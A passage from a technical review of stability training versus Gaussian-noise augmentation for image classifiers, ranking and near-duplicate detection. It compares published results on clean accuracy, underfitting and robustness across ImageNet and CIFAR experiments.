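| Thumbnails of 30,000 pixels | 7,160 | 7,172 | 12 |
| Random crops, 10 pixels smaller | 7,298 | 7,322 | 24 |

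These gains are small. Correcting the ranking of just 28 of the 14,000 triplets would raise the score by 56 points, and Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also don't say whether the ordinary network received the same amount of fine-tuning on clean images, so extra training could account for some of the improvement.

They write that the stabilized network scores higher on distorted images than the ordinary network does on the originals. This is true for JPEG compression and crops, but on thumbnails the stabilized network scores 7,172, below the ordinary network's 7,312 on the originals. Compared with its own score on the originals, the stabilized network loses more points than the ordinary one on thumbnails (196 against 152) and crops (46 against 14), and fewer only under JPEG compression (8 against 26). Its whole advantage on thumbnails and crops comes from ranking the original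 images slightly better.

The table still supports the narrower claim that stability training did not harm the clean task. The strength of this result depends on the noise level, which Zheng and colleagues do not give for these scores. They list a noise level of 0.2 and a stability weight of 0.1 for one of their near-duplicate detection results, which also used the ranking embeddings. If the ranking scores come from the same network, stability training preserved clean performance at the noise level where noise augmentation lost 31%. That would be the paper's best evidence for the method, although a weight of 0.1 also limits how strongly the noisy images can affect training.

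### ImageNet classification

For classification, Zheng and colleagues trained Inception on the 1.2 million ImageNet training images and tested it on the 50,000 validation images, both unmodified and after JPEG compression. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices.

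| | Clean | JPEG at quality 50 | JPEG at quality 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1, ordinary training | 77.8% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Top-1, stability training | 77.9% | 75.7% | 67.9% |
| Top-5, ordinary training | 93.9% | 92.4% | 83.0% |
| Top-5, stability training | 93.6% | 92.7% | 88.3% |

Stability training clearly helped under heavy JPEG compression. At quality 10, the ordinary network lost 16.7 points of top-1 accuracy and the stabilized one lost 10.0, although neither was deliberately trained on JPEG artifacts. At quality 50, the gain was only 0.6 points. The ordinary network was also a strong baseline. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), which introduced this version of the Inception architecture, reported 93.3% top-5 accuracy from seven networks combined.

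On clean images, top-1 accuracy barely changed and top-5 accuracy fell by 0.3 points. Zheng and colleagues say this drop is within the statistical error of 0.3%, citing *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers' report on the annual competition. The organizers repeatedly resampled the test images to measure how much each entry's score varied. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error rate of 6.66%, with a 99.9% confidence interval from 6.40% to 6.92%, or about 0.3 points either way.

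An interval of this kind describes one network's score and is too wide for comparing two networks on the same images. An image that both get wrong adds equally to both error rates, so it doesn't affect the difference. The 0.3-point difference is 150 images, and the networks made roughly 3,050 and 3,200 top-5 errors. In a standard paired test, that difference would be significant at the 95% level if the networks shared more than about 200 errors. If the true gap before rounding were only 100 images, it would still be significant if they shared about 60% of their errors. A network and its fine-tuned copy probably overlap at least that much, so the small fall in top-5 accuracy is likely to be real for this pair of networks. The 0.1-point rise in top-1 accuracy is only about 50 images, too few to treat as an improvement.

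A small loss of clean accuracy would not undermine stability training, given the gain at quality 10. A more serious problem is that these experiments include no network trained with noise augmentation. They show that stability training reduces clean accuracy only slightly compared with ordinary training, but not that noise augmentation would have reduced it more. Laermann and colleagues later compared the two methods on another network, and the results favoured stability training. The 2016 evidence of underfitting comes only from ranking, which Hendrycks and Dietterich don't mention when they repeat the claim in a paper about classification.

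### Near-duplicate detection

The third task was to detect near-duplicates, which are two versions of the same picture, such as an original and its thumbnail. Zheng and colleagues paired 650,000 images from Google Image Search with distorted copies. For comparison, they took 900,000 pairs of different images. Both images in each pair came from the same search, so they often had a subject in common. The detector classifies a pair as near-duplicates if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold.

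Stability training brought the copies closer together. With JPEG compression at quality 50, the share of true pairs less than 0.1 apart rose from 76% to 86%. In one example, the distance fell from 0.106 to 0.013. Near-duplicate detection also improved. At 98% precision, meaning that 98% of the flagged pairs were true near-duplicates, the stabilized network found 3% more of the JPEG pairs. At 99.5% precision, it found 1% more of the thumbnail pairs. Detection also depends on keeping different images apart, so these results rule out the possibility that the network brought copies together by giving every image the same output.

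In the lecture slides *Towards Robust Deep Learning*, Zheng (2018) reports that Google Image Search deployed stability training. But the near-duplicate experiments also lack a noise-augmentation baseline, so they cannot show which of the two methods is better, or why.

### Why the ranking score fell

Underfitting is a plausible explanation for the scores of 6,300 and 5,065. Strong noise hides the fine texture and slight colour differences that separate similar pictures. A network trained to order noisy triplets may therefore rely on coarser features and fit the clean triplets less well too. Zheng and colleagues did not report the loss on clean training triplets, which would have tested this directly.

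The test score is an especially poor measure of fit here because the training and test labels come from different sources. A model that reproduced the golden feature's judgements perfectly would score 7,165 on the human triplets, less than the 7,312 that the ordinary network achieved. A lower score therefore doesn't have to mean a worse fit to the similarity data. A fall to 5,065 is large enough to make a worse fit likely, but the score doesn't measure fit directly.

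The noise-augmented networks may instead have adapted to their training noise. If so, they would rank noisy triplets better than clean ones, but Zheng and colleagues give no scores on noisy triplets. They describe the noisy images as extra samples, which suggests that clean images remained in the training set and makes this explanation somewhat less likely. Forgetting is also possible if the runs started from a trained network. A shortage of training images seems the least likely cause, because about 14 million were available.

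The comparison also gave noise augmentation little chance to do well. Zheng and colleagues searched over noise levels and weights for stability training, but they report results for noise augmentation at only two noise levels, both high. They report no noise-augmented network at 0.04, the level they single out for ImageNet, although the loss in ranking score might have been much smaller at that level.

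Zheng's later accounts put less emphasis on underfitting. The 2018 slides describe the aim as making the network behave similarly on a distorted image "even if network is wrong", and do not mention underfitting. The abstract of Zheng's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Structure for Scalable and Robust Deep Learning* (2018), calls stability training a form of stochastic data augmentation, whereas the 2016 paper presented it as an alternative to augmentation.

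## When training on noisy images with true labels lowers clean accuracy

Later image classification experiments test the underfitting claim more directly than the 2016 ranking scores do, because some of them measured how well noise-augmented networks fit their training images. Some networks lost no clean accuracy when trained with strong noise, while others lost more than 40 points. Much of this variation depends on the noise level, the share of clean images in training, whether the network had already learned the task, and the network's size relative to the dataset.

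### Clean training accuracy on ImageNet

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained six Inception v3 networks on ImageNet from scratch, each for 130 epochs (passes through the training set). They trained one on clean images only. For the other five, they added Gaussian noise to every training image, drawing the noise level at random between zero and a set maximum.

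| Maximum noise level | Clean training accuracy | Clean test accuracy | Noisy training accuracy | Noisy test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 90.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 89.9% | 75.2% | 85.7% | 70.9% |
| 0.4 | 87.7% | 74.2% | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| 0.6 | 86.1% | 73.3% | 71.7% | 59.7% |
| 0.8 | 84.6% | 72.4% | 65.2% | 54.0% |

Clean training accuracy was 6.9 points lower at the highest noise level than with no noise. Accuracy is a coarser measure than the loss, but a drop this large is good evidence that the networks underfit the clean task. The training set included nearly clean images, and every network did better on clean images than on noisy ones, so adaptation to one noise level doesn't explain the drop.

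Clean test accuracy fell by 3.5 points, about half as much as training accuracy. The gap between the two narrowed from 15.6 points to 12.2, so the noise also reduced overfitting, which partly offset the worse fit.

At moderate noise levels the effect was small. Maximum noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 lowered clean test accuracy by 0.4 and 0.7 points, whereas noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2 cut the 2016 ranking score by 14% and 31%. The average noise level for the classification networks was only half the maximum, which may explain some of the difference. Ranking similar pictures probably also depends more on fine detail than classification does.

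### Poor generalization on CIFAR-10

Noise augmentation reduces clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10, apparently for a different reason. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), Lopes, Yin and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, a network with unusually wide layers, on noise levels of up to 0.1. Its clean accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 96.2% without noise. The accuracy of another design, Shake-Shake, fell from 96.8% to 94.6%. The 94.1% was apparently the best Wide-ResNet result they achieved with noise over the whole image, because they reported the setting with the highest clean accuracy if none reached their minimum of 96.5%.

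Ford and colleagues trained the same Wide-ResNet design and measured how well it fitted noisy images. At a noise level of 0.025, it correctly classified 100% of the noisy training images and 94.8% of the noisy test images. At 0.15 the figures were 99.9% and 77.5%, and at 0.25 they were 99.4% and 62.2%.

A network that can classify 99.9% of its training images through this much noise has spare capacity. Ford and colleagues don't give its accuracy on clean training images, but that was probably close to 100% too, because their noise levels started at zero. Its errors were on new images, as expected when a network has too few training images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million. The direct test would be to repeat the CIFAR-10 experiment with more data, which neither group did.

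Image size probably matters as well. A network can average over $n$ neighbouring pixels to divide independent pixel noise by $\sqrt{n}$. An object part that spans a quarter of the image in each direction covers 64 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, and 3,136 pixels in an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide. Averaging over that part divides the noise by 8 on CIFAR-10 and by 56 on ImageNet. For features of the same relative size, noise of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is therefore comparable to noise of 0.7 on ImageNet, and the same noise level makes the task harder on CIFAR-10. Inception v3 lost 2.6 and 3.5 points of clean test accuracy at maximum noise levels of 0.6 and 0.8, somewhat more than the 2.1 points that Wide-ResNet lost at 0.1.

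### Fine detail and Patch Gaussian

If the network fits its training images, it must be using features that work less well on new ones. Lopes and colleagues suggest that the network stops using fine detail. Natural images contain much less fine detail than broad shapes and shading, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so the noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy images learns to smooth its input, and then ignores fine detail even in clean images.

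They tested this by filtering images to leave only fine detail. Networks trained with Gaussian noise classified these images less accurately than ordinary networks did. The maximum noise level here was raised to 1.0 to make the effect easier to see, so the effect may be weaker at the maximum of 0.1 used for the accuracy results.

Their object-detection results fit the same explanation. On COCO, a standard set of photographs with labelled objects, noise augmentation lowered the detector's average precision on clean images from 33.2 to 29.3. The score fell by 16% for small objects and by 9% for large ones.

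Lopes and colleagues propose Patch Gaussian, which adds noise only inside a square placed at random in the image and keeps the true label. The noise level varies between 0 and 1.0, ten times the maximum they used for noise over the whole image.

| Clean accuracy | No noise | Noise on whole image | Patch Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Shake-Shake, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
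| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | 78.6% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

Patch Gaussian also made the networks more robust. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 75.3 when trained without noise, 73.9 with noise on the whole image and 71.4 with Patch Gaussian. For the much deeper ResNet-200, the scores were 67.5, 65.8 and 60.4.

Patch Gaussian did not lower ResNet-200's clean accuracy, even though noise covered about 90% of the pixels on average. The patch was 350 pixels wide, wider than the image, and its centre could lie anywhere in the image, so noise covered the entire image in nearly a third of cases. Weaker noise over the whole image, with a maximum of 0.2, lowered clean accuracy to 78.1%. A small clean area in most training images may be enough to keep the network using fine detail. ResNet-50 still lost 0.4 points with Patch Gaussian,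 but ResNet-200 and both CIFAR-10 networks kept or improved their clean accuracy while training on noisy images with true labels, so avoiding the loss doesn't always require a different target.

### Keeping some training images clean

Leaving some images free of noise has a similar effect. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) varied the noise level and the share of noisy images on CIFAR-10. Making just 5% of the training images noisy substantially reduced the test loss on noisy images. On clean images, the test loss stayed low at a noise level of 0.1 even as the share of noisy images grew. At a noise level of 0.5 it rose, especially when most of the training images were noisy.

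On ImageNet, keeping half of each batch clean does much to preserve clean accuracy. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with noise on the other half of each batch. They tuned the noise level and found the best results at about 0.5.

| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Fine-tuned with noise at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
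| Clean accuracy | 76.1% | 75.9% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | 39.2% | 49.4% |
| ImageNet-C without the noise corruptions | 42.3% | 47.1% |

The gain on blur, weather and digital corruptions shows that the network learned more than how to recognize Gaussian noise. But accuracy in fog fell from 46% to 44%. When the noise level varied among the five that ImageNet-C uses, clean accuracy stayed at 76.1%, but accuracy on the corruptions other than noise rose only to 45.2%.

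Earlier studies had found that training on noise gave little or no benefit on corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that one of these studies used much stronger noise, and that Ford and colleagues used a different network, trained it from scratch and added noise to every image. For a more direct comparison, Rusak's group applied their own method to Inception v3. With noise at 0.4, clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1% and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 7.9 points. In the earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, which used noise of up to 0.4, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.2% and accuracy on ImageNet-C rose by 3.9 points.

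This comparison changes the starting point, the share of clean images and the distribution of noise levels together, so it can't show which of them protected clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained ResNet-50 from scratch for 120 epochs, but they don't give the figures or say whether clean accuracy suffered. They also didn't fine-tune a copy on clean images alone. They found that lowering the learning rate late in fine-tuning helped a great deal, so some of the improvement in Inception v3 may have come from the additional training.

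### Fine-tuning without clean images

Clean accuracy can fall even when training starts from an already trained network. In *Distortion Robust Image Classification Using Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned VGG16, an older and very large network, on images with noise of variance 0.1 to 0.5 (a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.7). They mention no clean images in the fine-tuning data. Clean accuracy fell from 88.4% to 65.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 49.6% on ImageNet, where the 92.6% is probably top-5 accuracy.

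Underfitting alone would not explain the ImageNet result. After fine-tuning, the network correctly classified 55.3% of noisy images but only 49.6% of clean ones, although clean images are easier. It had adapted to heavy noise and lost some of its earlier ability to classify clean images. Even the mildest training images were very noisy, so nothing in the fine-tuning would have corrected this.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, also appear to have used only distorted images, but accuracy on clean images barely changed. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a model that divides an image into small squares and learns which of them to combine), on 10,000 ImageNet images with Gaussian noise or blur. Fine-tuning lasted at most ten epochs with a small learning rate, and the strongest noise level was about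 0.26.

The milder noise and gentler training probably both helped. Gao and colleagues also found that blurring an image changed the network's internal features by about as much after fine-tuning on blur as before, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved most of what the network had learned. But they tested on only 1,000 images, too few to detect a drop in clean accuracy as small as those Ford and colleagues measured at moderate noise. The 10,000 training images came from ImageNet's validation set, so they were new to the network, and training on new images may have offset a small drop.

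### Mixtures of distortions

Robustness to noise usually doesn't carry over to blur. Gao and colleagues saw almost no transfer in either direction. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, had found much the same with VGG16, which they fine-tuned on batches that were half clean. Their scores for 50 ImageNet classes average accuracy over a range of distortion strengths:

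| Fine-tuned on | Noisy images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 52% | 28% |
| Clean and noisy images | 77% | 30% |
| Clean and blurred images | 49% | 67% |
| Clean, noisy and blurred images | 77% | 63% |
| Three networks combined | 78% | 68% |

The combined system has separate networks for clean, noisy and blurred images, plus a small network that sets the weight given to each. A single network trained on both distortions did nearly as well, scoring a few points lower on blur. Its training batches contained half as many blurred images as those of the network trained on blur alone, so limited capacity may not explain the difference.

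Dodge and Karam closed the gap with a smaller network. Each distortion has its own early layers, which detect edges and texture, but all distortions share the later layers. On three other datasets, this network scored higher than the full combination, with only about a fifth more weights than one ordinary VGG16. Noise and blur thus seem to conflict in the early layers. Noise adds fine detail that the network should ignore, while blur removes detail that it would normally use.

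Mixing distortions also seems to protect clean accuracy, though not completely. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hossain and colleagues, clean accuracy was 88.4% before fine-tuning, 65.5% after fine-tuning on noise, 68.8% after fine-tuning on blur, and 83.4% after fine-tuning on both. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 92.6%, 49.6%, 55.4% and 75.8%. A clean image has less fine-grained variation than a noisy one and more than a blurred one, so a network that has learned to handle both distortions may classify clean images better.

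### Network size

If noise augmentation causes underfitting by using up capacity, larger networks should lose less clean accuracy. The ImageNet results of Lopes and colleagues are consistent with this. With noise of up to 0.1, ResNet-50 lost 0.8 points and ResNet-200 gained 0.1. With noise of up to 0.2, ResNet-200 lost 0.5 points, so a larger network may tolerate more noise before its accuracy drops. The researchers compared only two sizes and don't report training accuracy, which would show whether ResNet-200 did better because it fitted the training images better.

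On CIFAR-10, network size made little difference. Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, trained a Wide-ResNet with layers 40% as wide as those in Lopes and colleagues' network. Training with noise of up to 0.1 lowered its clean accuracy by 2.3 points, from 93.9% to 91.7%, compared with 2.1 points for the wider network. The two groups used different training procedures, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the finding that Wide-ResNet fits noisy CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, the narrower network lost 5.0 points, which again suggests that the number of images matters more than the number of weights.

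One experiment found that larger networks did worse. Avrutskiy (2023), in *Training Image Derivatives*, trained simple, fully connected networks to work out the position of a cube from a small picture of it. This is a regression task, where the network predicts coordinates instead of a class. Avrutskiy measured error on clean training images, which few other studies report. The noise level was 0.055 on every image, and the errors below are percentages of the normal spread of the coordinates:

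| Weights | Training error, trained without noise | Training error, trained with noise | Test error, trained without noise | Test error, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 0.80% | 1.87% | 1.04% | 2.17% |
| 1.5 million | 0.40% | 1.61% | 0.60% | 1.93% |
| 4 million | 0.26% | 1.65% | 0.43% | 2.47% |
| 12 million | 0.26% | 2.31% | 0.45% | 3.98% |

Training with noise raised the error on clean training images in all four networks. The error slightly more than doubled in the smallest network and grew almost ninefold in the largest. Judged by training error alone, all four underfit. But as the networks got larger, their error on noisy training images continued to fall slowly, while their error on clean test images and at other noise levels eventually rose. The larger networks had fitted one noise level too closely.

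More capacity made this worse because every training image had the same noise level. Lopes and colleagues varied the noise level from zero upwards, so their larger network also had nearly clean images to learn from. A larger network therefore seems to help when the range of noise levels includes clean images, and can hurt when it doesn't. No experiment has tested this by varying both network size and noise range in the same set of networks.

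### Overconfident labels

Very strong noise can hide so much of an image that nobody could be sure what it shows, yet the true label still gives one class a probability of 100%. Suppose that 60% of the images that look like a certain noisy smudge are foxes and 40% are dogs. If the network gives "fox" a probability of $r$, its average loss on such images is

$$-0.6 \ln r - 0.4 \ln (1 - r)$$

The loss is lowest at $r = 0.6$, where it is 0.67. A network that can't tell the individual images apart will learn $r = 0.6$ from ordinary labels, because 60% of them are "fox". Overconfident labels do no harm on average in this case.

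A large network may instead learn to identify each training image despite the noise and assign its label a probability near 1. Its training loss then falls close to zero, but if it is equally confident on new images, giving "fox" 99% every time, its average loss on them is 1.85. The Wide-ResNet that correctly classified 99.4% of noisy training images but only 62.2% of noisy test images may have learned this way. For such a network, overconfident labels lead to overfitting rather than the underfitting that Zheng and colleagues proposed.

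Siedel and colleagues tried making the labels less certain as the noise gets stronger. Their measure of strength, $\phi$, is the noise level multiplied by the fraction of the image that the noise covers. The true class keeps a probability of $1 - 0.7\phi^2$, and the other classes share the rest. They based the formula on a study of how well people recognize noisy images.

With noise over the whole image, the softer labels changed clean accuracy from 91.7% to 91.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.9% to 68.7% on CIFAR-100, differences no larger than the variation between repeated runs. But the noise level never exceeded 0.1, so the paper's labeling formula hardly changed the labels, always leaving the true class with a probability of at least 99.3%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether softer labels would help under heavy noise.

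Their Patch Gaussian experiment is a better test because the noise level reached 1.0 over as much as 61% of the image, and the probability that the label assigned to the true class could fall to about 74%. Softer labels raised clean accuracy from 94.3% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-100 or on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may be unrelated to noise. When Lopes and colleagues softened all labels by a fixed amount, ResNet-50 improved by 0.3 points without noise and by 0.5 points with Patch Gaussian.

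Stability training doesn't solve this problem either, because its target also doesn't depend on how much of the object the noise has hidden. If a network assigns a probability of 98% to "fox" for a clean photograph, the target for the noisy copy is also 98%, even if the noise hides the fox completely.

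## Direct comparisons and failed replications

Three groups have retested stability training, and their results conflict. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that it made a network less robust. Laermann and colleagues found it safer than noise augmentation. In *A Self-Supervised Feature Map Augmentation (FMA) Loss and Combined Augmentations Finetuning*, Kapoor, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) found stability training much better than augmentation on mixed distortions. However, they could not confirm that Gaussian noise alone makes a network robust in general.

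### The failed test on ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 for five epochs with the cross-entropy form of the stability loss. They added uniform noise, which their benchmark's rules allow, of up to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, and tried stability weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All nine combinations had a higher mCE than the original network's 76.7. Robustness did not improve even on the benchmark's noise corruptions, which most resemble the training noise.

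The 2019 version moves this result to an appendix and reports a small improvement on ImageNet-P, a companion benchmark of short image sequences with slight distortions. The benchmark's flip rate measures how often a network's top prediction changes within a sequence, relative to AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a mean flip rate of 57% for the best stabilized network and 58% for the original. The stability loss rewards consistent predictions whether or not they are correct, so a network's predictions could plausibly change less often without becoming more accurate.

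Neither version gives the nine mCE values, so the increase could be a tenth of a point or several points. They also don't report clean accuracy or any test of noise augmentation, so the experiment doesn't show which method underfits.

The training noise was also very weak. Uniform noise with a maximum shift of 0.1 has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.058. With a stability weight of 0.1, the slope penalty matches that of noise augmentation at a noise level of $0.058 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.018. At the weakest setting, the equivalent level is 0.0006. Rusak and colleagues got their best results on the same architecture with noise of about 0.5.

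Weak noise can explain why robustness didn't improve, but not why it got worse in all nine runs. Fine-tuning for five epochs is not harmful in itself, since in the same paper it lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 74.5 and slightly reduced its clean error when the images had equalized contrast. The cross-entropy form may have contributed, because with such faint noise it mainly rewards confident predictions, including wrong ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich did not try the KL form, which would have tested this.

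### ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes

Laermann and colleagues tested a much wider range of settings. Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained from random weights for 30 epochs on 90,000 undistorted images from 200 ImageNet classes. Each later run trained this network for 10 more epochs. For stability training, they tried three weights for the stability loss, from 0.01 to 10, and four noise levels, from 0.01 to 1.0. For noise augmentation, they used the same noise levels and added noise either to every image or to a random half.

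They compared the best and worst networks at a test noise level of 0.05, which they considered realistic. Adding noise to every image gave the highest peak performance at that level, but did worse than stability training at other levels. Adding noise to only half the images reduced the loss at other levels but also lowered the peak. With unfavourable settings, noise augmentation severely reduced accuracy on clean images, while the results of stability training varied much less with the settings.

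The noise levels help explain the size of the damage. At a level of 1.0, the typical shift in a pixel's value is as large as the whole range from black to white, so a network fine-tuned only on such images gets very little information about the original pictures. Stability training at the same noise level still includes every clean image with its label. Laermann and colleagues call the damage catastrophic forgetting, whereas Zheng and colleagues had attributed it to underfitting.

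One check by Laermann and colleagues gives some support to underfitting. In 10 epochs, stability training processes each image 20 times, 10 times clean with a label and 10 times noisy without one, while noise augmentation processes it only 10 times. They therefore also ran noise augmentation for 20 epochs, which equalized the number of images processed but gave noise augmentation twice as many labelled examples. The best network barely improved. The worst improved considerably, although the spread between settings was still wider than with stability training. Longer training on noisy images should help a network that underfits, but there is no obvious reason it would help a network recover what it had forgotten about clean images. The evidence is indirect because they chose the worst network by its accuracy on noisy images.

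Their choice of checkpoints could hide underfitting, because they kept the epoch from each run with the highest accuracy on clean validation images. If clean accuracy fell steadily during a run, they would keep the first epoch and discard the later, more heavily damaged ones. They applied this rule to both methods, but it raises the reported clean accuracy most for runs in which training does the most harm. Even so, the worst noise-augmented networks did badly on clean images, so none of their 10 epochs produced a network that classified clean images well.

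Adding noise to half of the images is equivalent, on average, to using the equally weighted mixed loss, which corresponds to a stability weight of 0.5. The middle weight in the search, about 0.32, is close to this. Comparing half-noisy training with stability training at that weight and the same noise level would show fairly directly whether the change of target matters. The published curves don't allow this comparison because they show only the best and worst networks and the overall range.

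Laermann and colleagues also tested each method on distortions it had not trained on. When they trained on shrunken and re-enlarged images and tested on JPEG compression, even the best augmented network scored nearly 10% below the baseline, while stability training did not lower the score. For every noise-like test distortion, including JPEG compression and resizing, stability training worked best with Gaussian noise as the training distortion, whereas augmentation always worked best when the training and test distortions matched. Training on noise-like distortions did not noticeably improve either method's performance on rotations or crops.

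### The symmetrized loss for rotations

A noisy copy is clearly a degraded version of its original, so it makes sense to use the clean output as the target. A rotated photograph isn't degraded in the same way, and either version could serve as the reference. For such distortions, Laermann and colleagues average the KL divergence in both directions:

$$D_{\mathrm{sym}}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\bigr) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

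Symmetrizing the divergence changes little when the two outputs are similar. For an original output of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a rotated one of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the ordinary KL divergence is 0.184 and the symmetrized one is 0.188. The difference grows when one output is confident and the other is not. If the network gives the original (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the rotated copy one third for each class, and the gradient flows through both outputs, the ordinary loss pushes down the original's correct logit with a strength of 0.09, and the symmetrized loss with a strength of 0.37. The symmetrized loss therefore pushes the confident output towards the undecided one about four times as strongly.

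This fits the results of training on rotations. The symmetrized loss gave better accuracy than the ordinary stability loss at every test angle above zero, and the best accuracy of any method up to 30 degrees. On unrotated images, the ordinary loss did better, and the worst network trained with the symmetrized loss fell below the baseline, while the worst trained with the ordinary loss did not. The training rotations ranged up to 180 degrees and the weights up to 10, so some settings would have pulled the predictions for upright images hard towards those for upside-down copies. Matching outputs therefore reduced accuracy on clean images, although training used no true labels for the distorted images.

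### Several distortions at once

Kapoor and colleagues began with VGG-16 networks that scored 89.82% on CIFAR-10 and 79.77% on 200 ImageNet classes. They chose seven distortions: higher and lower brightness, higher and lower saturation, blur, Gaussian noise, and salt-and-pepper noise, which makes scattered pixels much lighter or darker. They set the strength of each distortion to reduce accuracy by about 10 points, except for lower saturation on CIFAR-10, which could not reduce it that much. Gaussian noise needed a level of about 0.08.

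The simplest experiment fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 network on one distortion at a time for 30 epochs. With Gaussian noise, augmentation reached 89.3% on clean images and 87.7% on noisy ones, while stability training reached 89.8% and 88.3%. Both methods recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise. At this moderate noise level, augmentation showed little sign of reducing accuracy on clean images.

The gap widened when they applied five distortions to each image at once. Brightening and darkening would cancel out, so they used two combinations and switched between them every epoch. One raised brightness and saturation and the other lowered them, and both included blur and the two kinds of noise. The averages below are calculated from their results:

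| Accuracy | Before fine-tuning | Augmentation | Stability training | Feature-map loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.82% | 88.14% | 89.91% | 88.97% |
| CIFAR-10, one distortion | 81.1% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10, five distortions | 37.0% | 51.4% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet subset, clean | 79.77% | 78.14% | 81.01% | 81.19% |
| ImageNet subset, one distortion | 69.1% | 68.2% | 71.4% | 71.6% |
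| ImageNet subset, five distortions | 16.0% | 30.6% | 48.6% | 46.6% |

Augmentation lowered clean accuracy by about 1.7 points on both datasets. Stability training changed it by only nine images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-10 and raised it by 1.2 points on the ImageNet subset. Augmentation did slightly better than stability training only on Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, and it did worse than the starting network on brightness, saturation and blur.

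On images with five distortions, the augmented model scored nearly 20 points lower than the stability-trained one, even though it had trained on the same combinations of distortions with true labels. This may be underfitting, but Kapoor and colleagues don't report the training accuracy needed to check. Using clean predictions instead of true labels as targets seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, because VGG-16 probably classified most of its clean training images confidently, so the two targets would be nearly the same.

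The share of clean images may explain more of stability training's advantage. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that augmentation on the ImageNet subset would take 50 days with eight copies of each image, one clean and seven distorted, but 6 days with the combined distortions. Six days is about the time needed for one copy per image, so the augmented network may have seen no clean images during fine-tuning. That would have given stability training an advantage unrelated to how it treats distorted copies.

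They also tried to reproduce Zheng and colleagues' claim that Gaussian noise can stand in for many kinds of distortion. In their tests, stability training with Gaussian noise alone improved robustness only to Gaussian noise and similar noise, such as salt-and-pepper, and reduced robustness to other distortions. They trained on several distortions at once because of this result, but they give no figures for it.

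### Matching feature maps instead of outputs

The last column of the table shows a loss that Kapoor and colleagues designed themselves. The stability loss compares only the final probabilities, whereas their feature-map augmentation loss compares the clean and distorted images in every layer. A feature map is the grid of values that a layer computes from an image, with high values where the layer has detected a particular pattern. If $f_\ell(x)$ holds the $\kappa_\ell$ values in layer $\ell$ and $\overline{f_\ell(x)}$ is their mean, the loss over $L$ layers is

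$$J_{\mathrm{FMA}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{\kappa_\ell} \left\| \frac{f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')}{\overline{f_\ell(x)}} \right\|^2$$

This term replaces the stability loss and also needs no label for the distorted image. Dividing by the mean keeps layers with large values from dominating. It also stops the network from lowering the loss simply by shrinking all its features, because the difference and the mean would shrink together.

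This loss is stricter than the stability loss because it penalizes differences between two images' early feature maps even when their output probabilities are the same. The extra constraint brought no consistent benefit. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise alone, clean accuracy fell to 88.8%, a point below stability training, and accuracy on noisy images was about the same. With combined distortions, clean accuracy was lower than under stability training on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on the ImageNet subset.

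### Later replications

The closest later comparison uses Gaussian noise alone. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis trained ResNet-18 with the KL form of the stability loss, and again with the same range of noise levels and true labels. They ran each version three times. The noisy test images contain impulse and shot noise and, on the two CIFAR datasets, speckle noise:

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Stability training |
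|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 94.3% | 91.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, noisy | 60.3% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
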